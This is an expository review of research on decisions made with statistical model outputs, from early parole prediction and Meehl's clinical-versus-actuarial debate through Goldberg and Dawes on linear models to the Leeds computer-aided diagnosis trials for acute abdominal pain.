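# Human Decisions Made with Statistical Models: Research since the 1970s and the Call for a Science of Human-AI Decision-Making

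## What it means to decide with a model's output

Model-assisted decision-making means making a decision after seeing a statistical model's prediction or recommendation. The person considers the model's output along with other information and still makes the decision. For instance, a weather forecaster may see a computed 80% chance of rain for tomorrow before issuing her own forecast. She can keep the 80%, raise it to 90%, or lower it to 60% because something in the morning's observations looks wrong to her. A doctor with a computed diagnosis and a parole board with a risk score are in the same position. People were making decisions this way long before most researchers began calling it human-AI decision-making, around 2018.

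Deciding with a model's output raises two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the forecaster or the formula predicts better, which a researcher can test by having each forecast a few hundred days separately and comparing the results. The second is how seeing the formula's forecasts affects the forecaster's own. Answering one question does not settle the other. A more accurate formula may not improve forecasters' work, because they may ignore it, and a less accurate one may still help if it tends to be right on the days when they are wrong.

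The field's vocabulary has obscured how much people contribute to a prediction. Ruscio (2000), for example, contrasts entirely intuitive prediction with prediction "aided to some extent by a statistical equation" and calls the latter the statistical approach. That category includes both people who only glance at a formula and formulas that run without human involvement.

### Who predicts better

The comparison between human judgment and statistical formulas began with parole. In a 1923 article, Hornell Hart, a little-known child welfare researcher in Iowa, proposed that parole boards give each prisoner a "prognostic score" and look up how men with similar scores had behaved after release. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) dates the start of statistical risk assessment to Hart's article, though Hart did not build a risk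 assessment instrument himself.

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons. He sat on a commission that the governor of Illinois had appointed to limit the damage because officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. For each man, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of offence and the work record, were favourable to success on parole. All 21 counted equally, so a clerk could have done the sum.

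This crude tally separated people sharply at the extremes. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, against 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five, according to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. Burgess also had prison psychiatrists' opinions to compare with the tally, but accounts of the results differ. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reproduces figures from a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. When two psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the tally. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69%. By these figures, the psychiatrists were slightly better at picking good risks and much worse at picking bad ones. Recht gives the same figures for the psychiatrists but 86% and 51% for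 the tally, which would mean it matched or beat both of them on each kind of prediction. Both versions of the comparison favour the psychiatrists, because they left many men undecided, presumably the hard cases, while the tally covered everyone.

The formula contained human judgement. One factor was a man's "social type", with labels such as hobo, gangster and ne'er-do-well, and somebody had to choose the label before it could be counted. Stevenson and Cox trace such categories to eugenic criminology, the period's doctrine that most crime came from a class of people born inferior. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society.

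Meehl's book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, turned scattered comparisons of this kind into the general question of whether statistical prediction or clinical judgement is more accurate. He confined the question to problems with a short list of possible outcomes (the prisoner reoffends or he does not) and a fixed body of information about the case. In statistical prediction, which Meehl called actuarial, a fixed rule computes the answer from recorded data and past frequencies. Clinical judgement means whatever goes on in a specialist's head. Meehl also used a wider word, "mechanical", for any step-by-step rule, whether or not it rests on past frequencies. Recht's example is the income threshold for a tax credit, which is mechanical without predicting anything.

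Meehl distinguished the kind of information from the way it is combined, and he compared only the ways of combining it. A formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn, just as a psychiatrist's general impression can draw on a test score. In all but one of the 16 to 20 studies he had gathered, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, and later reviews have reached the same conclusion.

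### When the person sees the formula's figure

Many clinicians replied that there was no need to compare clinical judgment with statistical prediction, because they used both. Grove and Meehl (1996) rejected this reply in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In their example, a man called Jones applies to train as a dentist. An equation predicts that he will succeed, but the admissions committee, using the same information, expects him to struggle. The committee cannot both admit and reject Jones, so it needs to know which method is more often right.

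That is correct about Jones, but a committee that has seen the equation's prediction may judge differently than it did before. It may defer to the prediction, hold more firmly to its own view, or reread the transcript for something it missed, so its accuracy has to be measured again. When the output is a probability, the person can also settle on a value between the model's and their own. A forecaster who would have put the chance of rain at 60% can see the computed 80% and choose a number in between.

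Illinois had used such an arrangement since 1933. Burgess described it to the American Prison Association in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (1936). When a man came up for parole, the prison's actuary told the board which risk group he belonged to and what share of that group had violated parole, which might be 1.5% for one inmate and 85% for another. The board also had a psychiatrist's report, a report on the man's prospects of a job and a home, and a hearing with the man. Its members then had to use their own judgement. Burgess thought that applying the figure too mechanically would defeat its purpose.

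Violations fell. At one prison they were 24.4% lower than Burgess had expected from the table. At another they were 40% lower, or 18.8% lower once he allowed for the board's habit of releasing mostly good risks. These figures don't show that the table caused the drop. Burgess gave part of the credit to better supervision and a more efficient justice system. The parole officers also received the predictions, and their job was to prevent the predicted violations. Most importantly, Burgess offered no comparison with similar cases that the same board had decided without the table.

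A study by Melton, which Meehl summarised in his book, came closer to measuring the effect. Fourteen counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 university freshmen, each after an interview of 45 minutes to an hour. An equation forecast the same grades from a test score and the student's rank in high school, and made smaller errors on average. When counsellors knew the equation's prediction before making their own, they tended to do worse than the equation alone, though the result was of borderline significance. Access to the actuarial table did help the poor predictors among them, who then did as well as the good ones.

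These are exceptions. Sustained study of what people do with a model's output began only around 1970.

### Three baselines

Melton's two findings, which appear contradictory, rest on different comparisons. To judge whether a model's output has helped, a researcher needs to know the accuracy of the person alone, the model alone, and the person with the model on comparable cases. The result is augmentation if the person with the model does better than the person alone, and complementarity if the person with the model also does better than the model alone. If the person is right in 75% of cases, the model in 80%, and the person with the model in 78%, the result is augmentation without complementarity.

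The value of such a result depends on the alternative. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar treat augmentation as the least one should expect. They note that many studies have achieved it mainly because the model was more accurate than the people, who could have improved by copying it every time. In that case, there may be no reason to involve a person other than law or ethics. Where the law requires a person to decide, the model can't be used alone, so going from 75% to 78% is a gain. Where it doesn't, keeping the person means two fewer correct decisions in every hundred than using the model alone.

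The arithmetic behind the 78% shows that complementarity would have to come from the cases where the person and the model disagree. If the person's errors have nothing to do with the model's, then in 100 yes-or-no cases both will be right in 60 and both wrong in 5. They will disagree in the other 35, with the model right in 20 and the person in 15. If the person keeps the shared answer whenever the two agree, her total depends only on how she settles the 35 disagreements. Always copying the model gives 80 correct answers, always ignoring it gives 75, and always knowing which of the two to trust would give 95. A total of 78 means that she chose correctly in 18 of the disagreements, and she needed 21 to beat the model.

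Suppose instead that the model is right in every case the person gets right, and in five more. They disagree only in those five, and the person is wrong each time, so no skill in choosing between them can raise the total above 80. Steyvers and Kumar therefore distinguish two ways of missing complementarity. Either the person and the model could not have done better together than the better one alone, because the gap in accuracy was too wide and their errors too alike, or they could have, but the person failed to make use of that potential.

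Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the model's output. In the example with unrelated errors, suppose she switched to the model's answer in 21 of the 35 disagreements, 12 times when the model was right and 9 times when it was wrong. The 9 switches to a wrong answer are over-reliance. In another 8 cases the model was right and she kept her own answer, which is under-reliance. The rate of reliance alone is a poor guide to the quality of her decisions. If she had still switched 21 times, but 20 times when the model was right and once when it was wrong, her total would have been 94 instead of 78.

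But this way of counting relies on outcomes she did not know when she decided, and a sensible decision to trust a good model will sometimes end badly. Researchers still disagree about what standard should replace the outcome, and the choice affects what their experiments can show.

### Scoring a probability

Counting correct answers suits a yes-or-no decision. It does not suit the forecaster, whose 80% is neither right nor wrong when the rain comes. For probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score. Count rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, take the gap between the stated probability and what happened, and square it. The average over many forecasts is the score, and lower is better. Here are three invented days:

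| Outcome | Model | Forecaster | Model's score | Forecaster's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 80% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Dry | 80% | 60% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Rain | 30% | 10% | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.390 | 0.393 |

The forecaster improved on the model on two days out of three but still scored slightly worse overall, because squaring the errors penalizes a confident miss heavily.

A forecaster also gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting honestly. If the chance of rain is really *q* and she states *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Her forecast doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when she states *q*. With a true chance of 80%, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while stating 100% gives 0.20 and stating 50% gives 0.25. Statisticians call any measure with this property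 a proper scoring rule.

Recht applies the same reasoning to groups. Among cases that look identical in the recorded data, the best single forecast under the Brier score is the rate at which the event occurs in that group. If it rains on 80% of the days for which the model forecasts an 80% chance of rain, a forecaster who raises or lowers the forecast for all of those days by the same amount will worsen the score. To improve it, she has to distinguish between the days. Suppose she can see that half of them have a 95% chance of rain and the other half 65%. Forecasting those figures lowers the expected score from 0.16 to about 0.14, where lower is better. So to improve on a well-made model, a person must know something about the individual case that isn't in the model's data, and must be right about how much it matters.

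### The traditions in order of date

- From 1954 psychologists who followed Meehl argued for letting the formula decide, and around 1970 Goldberg, in *Man Versus Model of Man*, pitted clinical psychologists against mathematical models of their own judgements.
- From 1972 doctors began to receive computed diagnoses for their own patients, and studies of what they did with them continued through the 1980s.
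- In the same decade the US Weather Service gave its forecasters computed probabilities of rain, which made it possible to score the guidance and the forecaster on the same days.
- Researchers on automation and on advice-taking then asked why people follow a faulty aid or disregard a good one.
- Modern machine learning revived the subject, and since about 2018 computer scientists have studied it as human-AI decision-making.
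- Some of them now train models to be strong where people are weak, with the joint result as the target.
- Others have called for a dedicated science of human-AI decision-making.

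## The case for letting the formula decide

The psychologists Paul Meehl, Lewis Goldberg and Robyn Dawes held that once a formula predicts better than people do, letting people override it will usually make the decisions worse. A person who is less accurate than the formula could still improve on it by overriding it in the right cases, but they saw little sign that people can tell which cases those are.

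Those who favored formulas still wanted to keep experts. Goldberg thought an expert should work as a scientist does, looking for new cues that improve prediction and for better ways of combining them. He objected to experts combining the cues in their heads, one case at a time.

### A model of the judge

Goldberg's best-known result applies when nobody has the outcome data needed to fit a formula. For example, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide, but seldom learns what happened afterwards. Goldberg proposed fitting a formula to the psychologist's ratings instead.

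The judge rates many cases, each described by the same set of numbers, and a linear regression finds the weights on those numbers that best reproduce his ratings. Those weights are a model of the judge, built only from his own judgments. For a new case, the model gives the rating he would typically give a similar one.

Goldberg tested this on ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the typical model it was 0.31, and 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists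 they were modeled on. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, the model was still more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time.

The explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two occasions, and that noise can only lower his accuracy. The model removes it. The model also discards any valid insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores mean something together that neither means alone. Goldberg wrote the model's advantage as the difference between these two effects:

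*G* · *R*ₑ · (1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the test scores predicts the diagnosis (0.46 here), and *R*ₛ is how well the judge's model reproduces his own ratings (0.77). *G* is the correlation between the two equations' predictions (0.68). *C* is the correlation between what the equations leave unexplained in the ratings and in the diagnoses (0.08). With these averages, the model gains about 0.07 in accuracy from consistency and loses about 0.05 by leaving out the judge's insight. So the clinicians had some insight beyond the weighted sum, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy by more than that insight added.

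The margin was small, and averaging the psychologists' ratings was another way to remove the noise. The average of all 29 had a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical model, and modelling that average did not improve it. But getting 29 opinions on every patient would be expensive. A formula developed earlier for the same task, which adds three of the MMPI scores and subtracts two others, reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist.

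Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, knew of one published exception. Loan officers at American banks judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right about 74% of the time, against 72% for models of their judgments. When Goldberg rescaled some very lopsided financial ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the models beat the loan officers they were based on. Dawes added that the ratio of each firm's assets to its liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

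### Random and equal weights

If a model of a judge beats the judge, it may be because it captures what he knows about how much each cue matters. In 1974 Dawes and his colleague Corrigan tested this by choosing the weights at random. They fixed only the direction, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour, and put all the variables on a common scale. They generated 10,000 such formulas for each task. Dawes gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes, including these four tasks:

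| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Models with random weights predicted about as well as the models of judges, or better. So the judges' sense of how much each cue mattered was no more useful than random weighting. The judges did need to know which variables to include and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

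Weights matter so little because formulas with quite different weights give similar answers. Take two unrelated scores, *X* and *Y*, on the same scale. The formulas *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80 with each other, and the correlation is higher still if the scores tend to rise together, as grades and test results often do. Fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in the cases used to fit them. Dawes said that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per variable to do better than equal weights on new cases. The grade predictions had 90 students for 10 variables, and equal weights did better. The diagnosis task had about 78 patients per variable, and fitted weights did clearly better. Equal weights are therefore a good default, but they are sometimes clearly less accurate than fitted ones.

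Dawes's most famous example subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they make love. Of 30 happily married couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, cautions that researchers should ask about happiness before a couple start counting, because one woman decided to file for divorce after doing the counting.

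Dawes and Corrigan wrote that experts have to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". Experts go wrong in the adding. In a study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. They rated individual features of each biopsy and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' own ratings of the features did predict survival.

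### The reviews

Dawes, Meehl and the psychologist David Faust made the case to a general scientific readership in "Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment", published in *Science* in 1989. They developed it in a handbook chapter, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993), which follows two rules from Meehl's book for a fair comparison. The person and the formula should have the same information, and the formula's measured accuracy should not be inflated by chance patterns in the data used to build it. They report that the formula has uniformly done better under these conditions.

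Formulas have often predicted better than people even when the people had more information. In Pennsylvania, parole interviewers who had met the prisoners and had their records rated the risks of releasing them. None of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with what the parolees did in the following year. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is still weak.

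The Pennsylvania figures are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the interviewers' judgments could be checked only for prisoners who were released. The parole board released about 85% of the prisoners and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases, so the prisoners who most worried the interviewers probably stayed in prison. Dawes and colleagues answer this objection by saying that critics have to invent a new explanation for each study, without data to support any of them. That is a fair reply about the literature as a whole, but the Pennsylvania study still can't show whether the interviewers were right about the prisoners who weren't released.

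The exceptions they found were mostly in medicine. In one study, an intensive-care doctor who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system. Dawes and colleagues respond that the formula could include whatever the doctor noticed, and they point out that a later version of the system outperformed doctors' judgements. This is a good answer to the question of how best to combine a given set of facts, but a hospital that has only the older version has a reason to let the doctor depart from it.

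Two later meta-analyses counted the results. Grove and colleagues compiled 136 comparisons in 2000, and Ægisdóttir and colleagues compiled 48 in 2006. Recht gives the shares:

| Review | Formula better | About equal | Clinician better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 52% | 38% | 10% |

In the larger review, "about equal" meant within roughly five percentage points, so ties were about as common as wins for the formula. Even in a tie, the formula is the better choice if it costs less than a specialist's time. When the formula won, it often won by a lot. According to earlier research cited by Neumann et al. (2021), combining information by rule can make predictions of how well people will perform, for example at work, 50% more accurate.

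### People who had the rule and departed from it

These counts do not measure what happens when a person sees the formula's answer and can change it. The advocates had much less evidence on that.

In a 1968 study, Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis in MMPI profiles. The rule was right about 70% of the time, and the experts were less accurate.

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, ran a similar test in which participants picked the winners of baseball's National League Most Valuable Player award between 1940 and 1961, excluding pitchers. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the candidate whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. Always following that rule would have produced 14 correct answers, which implies that there were 20 questions. Neither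 the participants who knew a lot about baseball nor those who knew little averaged 14. The less knowledgeable group did better, apparently because they used the rule more often, even though the experts were more likely to remember who had won.

These results count against complementarity but don't rule out augmentation, since someone who scored 13 with the rule might have scored 11 without it. They also cover only one level of accuracy, because Arkes and colleagues chose a 70% rule to match Goldberg's. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers had tested the arrangement in only a few contexts.

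Dawes ran a less formal test on his own colleagues. At the University of Oregon, a cut-off based on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the graduate applicants whom the psychology department's admissions committee went on to reject, and none of those it accepted. The following year he told the committee that it would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he secretly included anyone below it who seemed to have some special strength. Nobody noticed or rated any of these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with an unusual talent, there was another above it with a comparable one. The test shows that the cut-off matched the committee's decisions, but it can't show whether those decisions were right, since none of the rejected applicants enrolled.

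Dawes also made a moral argument against exceptions. If a committee admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it turns away someone with a higher score, who may have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. The person turned away is usually harder to identify than the person who benefits from the exception.

Few institutions were persuaded. Dawes knew of only four universities that used a linear formula in admissions, and all four used it just for a first screening. At a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, staff dropped Goldberg's diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, a reaction that researchers later studied as algorithm aversion.

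### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that the formula's long record of outperforming people follows almost automatically from how researchers score predictions. If 70 of 100 prisoners with identical records will reoffend, predicting "yes" for all of them is right 70 times. A parole board member who finds this too crude might say "yes" for only 70 of them, to match the rate. If the record is all she has, her choice of which 70 is no better than random. About 49 of the 70 will reoffend and about 9 of the other 30 won't, so she is right about 58 times, with each "no" lowering her expected number of correct predictions by 0.4.

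Recht proves that the best possible predictor is always a statistical rule, whether the score counts correct answers, money or squared errors (as the Brier score does). If everyone with the same record gets the same prediction, the best prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them and on how the researcher scores errors. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines which procedure is best.

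Recht calls the contest rigged, but the proof only partly explains why formulas have beaten people. It shows that no method using the same data can beat the best rule. It doesn't show that a particular formula, built from last decade's cases, will beat a particular doctor, who might have learned the same rates and apply them consistently. People lose to crude formulas largely because they are inconsistent and bad at adding things up, as Goldberg and Dawes found. Recht's argument does explain why a cleverer clinician can't overturn the result unless she knows something that isn't in the data.

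### How often an override must be right

Meehl's own example of such knowledge has become the standard one. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will rightly ignore the table and estimate his chance of going as near zero.

When each answer is either right or wrong, overriding the formula helps if the overrides are right more than half the time. Suppose the board member would get 70 answers right by saying "yes" for all 100 prisoners, but she says "no" for 10 about whom she knows something extra. If 8 of those 10 reoffend, she gains 8 correct answers and loses 2, for a total of 76. If 5 reoffend, her total stays at 70. If she picks the 10 at random, she can expect 3 of them to reoffend, for a total of 66. The threshold rises from 50% to 75% if wrongly predicting that a man will reoffend does three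 times as much harm as wrongly predicting that he will stay out of trouble.

The more accurate the formula, the stronger private information must be to justify overriding it. If Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 of 100 Fridays, a clue justifies betting against the table only if its rate on the Fridays he stays at home is more than nine times its rate on the Fridays he goes out. A broken leg easily meets that standard. But suppose he looks tired on 5 of the 10 Fridays he stays at home and on 18 of the 90 he goes out. Tiredness is a real clue, since it is two and a half times as common on the Fridays at home. Yet someone who predicts "no" whenever he looks tired will correct 5 of the table's errors and add 18 new ones. A perceptive person can therefore do worse than the table, and she may remember her 5 successes better than her 18 errors.

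She would do better if she gave a probability. If she lowers her forecast from 90% to 78% when he looks tired, and raises it to about 94% when he doesn't, her expected Brier score improves slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086. Private information that is far too weak to justify reversing a decision can still justify a small adjustment to a forecast.

Meehl accepted that clinicians might spot exceptions that the formula misses, such as a broken leg, but he replied that their hunches can be scored too. If a clinician says that a case is different, someone can count how often she has been right when she said so, and should ignore her if the table has done better. Dawes and colleagues would go further and add her clue to the formula. That works for a clue that recurs, such as tiredness, but less well for broken legs, because each kind of exception may be too rare to count and the next one may be a snowstorm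 or a funeral.

Economists have studied the same choice as a question about rules and discretion. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, consider medical guidelines that work almost as orders. Doctors commonly know things about a patient that the guideline leaves out. If they used that knowledge perfectly, discretion would be better than any guideline, but they may misjudge the odds. Knowing how well each fixed rule performs may not show whether discretion would do better. A result the paper describes implies that if treatment A would succeed for 60% of patients and treatment B for 50%, letting doctors choose could produce a success rate anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on how many patients only one treatment would help and how often the doctors pick the right one. The formula's superiority on average is therefore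 a good reason to demand evidence that overriding it helps, but it can't replace that evidence.

### The limits of the case

Meehl's claim covered only questions with a short list of possible answers, such as "Will this patient attempt suicide within a year?" He thought clinicians' expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, such as "What is troubling this patient?" He also required information in a form that a machine could process, which in 1954 often meant that a clinician had to observe the patient and write down a score. This requirement is much less restrictive now that large language models can, as Recht points out, process electronic health records.

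Formulas also go out of date. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within a few years. Dawes and colleagues also answered this objection, arguing that a formula can be revised whenever new outcomes come in, while most clinicians never find out what happened to their patients. Both points seem right, and a formula is easier to correct than a person if somebody has the job of correcting it.

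Recht's warning about lost expertise is harder for the advocates to answer. He argues that practitioners who spend too much time deferring to mechanical rules lose their skill and become complacent. Dawes's programme depends on that skill, because experts choose the variables and often measure them. If pathologists stopped reading biopsies closely because a formula supplied the prognosis, their skill would decline and the formula's inputs would get worse.

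The deepest disagreement is about averages. Dawes argues that the average represents people who each deserve the most accurate prediction available, and that using anything less accurate is "cheating the people we serve". Recht answers that doctors and judges often weigh benefits that no one has included in the score, and that the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average. Suppose a formula rates a man as high-risk, but a judge releases him because his daughter has no one else to look after her. The judge may agree with the formula about the risk. If the man reoffends, the release will still count as a wrong prediction, and the score will not include the benefit to his daughter.

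## Doctors and computer-aided diagnosis from 1972 to 1989

While Meehl's followers argued for letting the formula decide, a group in Leeds led by the surgeon Tim de Dombal built a program that would only advise. A doctor would describe a patient to the program, read the probabilities it computed, and then make his own diagnosis and choose the treatment. The group compared the computer to a stethoscope. A doctor can disregard a sound that conflicts with the rest of the case, and nobody says the stethoscope made the diagnosis. De Dombal thought such systems should make up for people's weaknesses, such as their difficulty combining a lot of statistical evidence, instead of competing with their strengths, according to Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*. The group later came to believe that using the computer could also train doctors.

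They chose acute abdominal pain, meaning pain that began within the past week, because it was common, it had few likely causes, and surgery often settled the diagnosis. It was also easy to misdiagnose. If a surgeon waits too long, an inflamed appendix may perforate. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) puts the death rate at 0.3% when the appendix is inflamed but intact and at 1.7% once it has perforated. A surgeon who operates too readily will open the abdomens of people who don't need surgery, which doctors call a negative laparotomy. A surgeon can always reduce one kind of error by making more of the other, so a study of a diagnostic aid has to report both.

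### How the program worked

The doctor recorded the patient's history and the findings of the examination on a standard form. The group had first checked whether different doctors recorded each sign the same way, and dropped signs that they interpreted too differently. The program then used Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each of seven conditions. One was "non-specific abdominal pain", the label for the roughly half of patients in whom nobody found a serious cause.

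Bayes' rule starts with how common each condition is and adjusts for how often patients with that condition have the signs in question. Suppose that a new patient's pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen and that the muscles there are tense. With invented frequencies for 100 past patients, the calculation goes like this:

| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patients | 30 | 50 | 20 |
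| Share whose pain moved | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Patients left | 21 | 10 | 2 |
| Share with tense muscles | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Patients left | 16.8 | 2 | 0.8 |

Of the 19.6 patients left at the end, 16.8 have appendicitis, so the probability of appendicitis is 86%, up from 30% before the doctor knew about either sign.

Multiplying the shares in this way assumes that, among patients with the same condition, one sign is no more likely when another is present. Liu and colleagues note that this version of the method, which statisticians call naive Bayes, counts the same evidence twice when signs tend to occur together. If the form listed the tense muscles again under another name as a third item, the probability would rise from 86% to 95%, although the doctor had learned nothing new. The Leeds program used 36 items, and some must have overlapped. Double counting often leaves the most probable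 diagnosis unchanged but makes the program's probability for it too high.

### The trials in Leeds

The first trial, published in 1972, covered 304 patients admitted to one surgical unit during 1971. The researchers entered into the program what the registrar, a mid-ranking doctor, found when he first saw each patient. The program's most probable diagnosis was correct in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was correct in 79.6%, the registrars in 77.0% and the most junior doctors in 72.2%.

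The program was better than the senior doctors at the most important decision, telling appendicitis from non-specific pain. It identified 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis, against the doctors' 75, and wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 6 patients with non-specific pain, against their 27. The senior doctors had the advantage of often seeing a patient hours later, when the signs were clearer, but the program's makers tested it in the hospital where they had built it, which favored the program. The researchers did not show the clinical team the program's results, to avoid influencing treatment. The trial therefore compared the program alone with the doctors alone, and did not test whether a doctor would do better with the program.

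A comparison on 472 patients tested some researchers' idea that doctors could estimate how often each symptom occurs in each disease, which would save collecting records from hundreds of patients. Hasman recounts that the program was significantly less accurate with doctors' estimates than with frequencies from patient records. This fits Dawes's finding that experts are better at choosing variables than at weighting them.

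Other medical programs of the period relied on experts for more than choosing variables. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred if-then rules based on specialists' knowledge, and ONCOCIN later used similar rules to advise on cancer chemotherapy. *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant*, which describes a program for all of internal medicine, notes that nobody had successfully adapted a program for a narrow field to more general use. Attempts to extend the Leeds program to gynaecological disorders and indigestion also failed.

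In 1974 the group reported on 552 patients. The program was right in 91.5% of cases and the senior clinician in 81.2%, much as before, but this time the doctors improved during the trial. The share of inflamed appendices that perforated before surgery fell from 36% to 4%. When the trial ended, the gains faded. Unless new doctors had replaced those in the trial, the gains presumably depended on something about the trial itself and not on lasting learning. But the computer, the form and the researchers' attention all went away together, so we can't tell from the fading which of them mattered.

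In a trial of a simplified system, the doctors' unaided accuracy rose from 73% to 84%, then fell back when the researchers stopped giving them feedback on their results. The doctors made these diagnoses without the computer's answer for each patient, so that answer can't explain the rise. The fall suggests that feedback worked partly by keeping the doctors careful, in addition to any lasting lessons. Most doctors got little feedback, unlike weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained.

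*Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977) reported similar findings. Doctors in the Leeds emergency department diagnosed 1,196 patients using a structured sheet, and the computer analysed each case afterwards. The doctors regularly received both sets of results. Their accuracy on surgical disorders rose from 40% before the study to 61%, compared with 69.9% for the computer. They also sent home 39% of patients without ill effects, up from 20%. Because the doctors again made their diagnoses before the computer analysed each case, the improvement may have come from the sheet, the feedback or being studied.

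### Eight hospitals

The largest trial took the program out of Leeds. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, studied 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight centres, from Sunderland to Brighton. The program ran on desktop computers and drew on the records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries. The researchers compared 4,075 patients from a baseline period with 12,662 from the period after the system arrived:

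| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Inflamed appendices that had perforated | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Patients endangered by a management error | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

Negative laparotomies also fell, from 313 a year to 174. Perforations fell at the same time, so surgeons had not simply become quicker or slower to operate. The difference in deaths could easily have been due to chance. Some of the gain in accuracy came from doctors leaving fewer diagnoses blank, since Adams and colleagues counted blanks as errors. But firm diagnoses that proved wrong also fell, from 44.0% of cases to 31.3%.

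The program was far less accurate than it had been in Leeds in 1971. In the 5,739 cases where doctors or research assistants ran it and the final diagnosis was known, its most probable diagnosis was correct 68.2% of the time. Doctors with the system were correct 65.3% of the time, much better than the 45.6% for doctors without it but slightly worse than the program. That looks like augmentation without complementarity, although the three figures come from different sets of patients.

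The study's weak point is its before-and-after design, which cannot separate the system's effect from the effects of other changes between the two periods. Adams and colleagues checked that the mix of patients and their arrival rate had stayed the same. That rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but another is that the doctors knew somebody was now checking their diagnoses. Liu and colleagues add that the centres followed different protocols and designs, and think it was wrong to report the results as one study.

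### Sutton's criticism

Sutton (1989) reviewed the field in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* and found poor trial design, bias, selective reporting and statistical naivety. He accepted that patients did better after the system arrived, but he thought much of the improvement came from the structured form and some from the feedback. He also thought the computer itself was less accurate than doctors.

Later that year, Sutton's *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989) reported a test of the program on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version was right in 56% to 62%. The doctors were right in 65%. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

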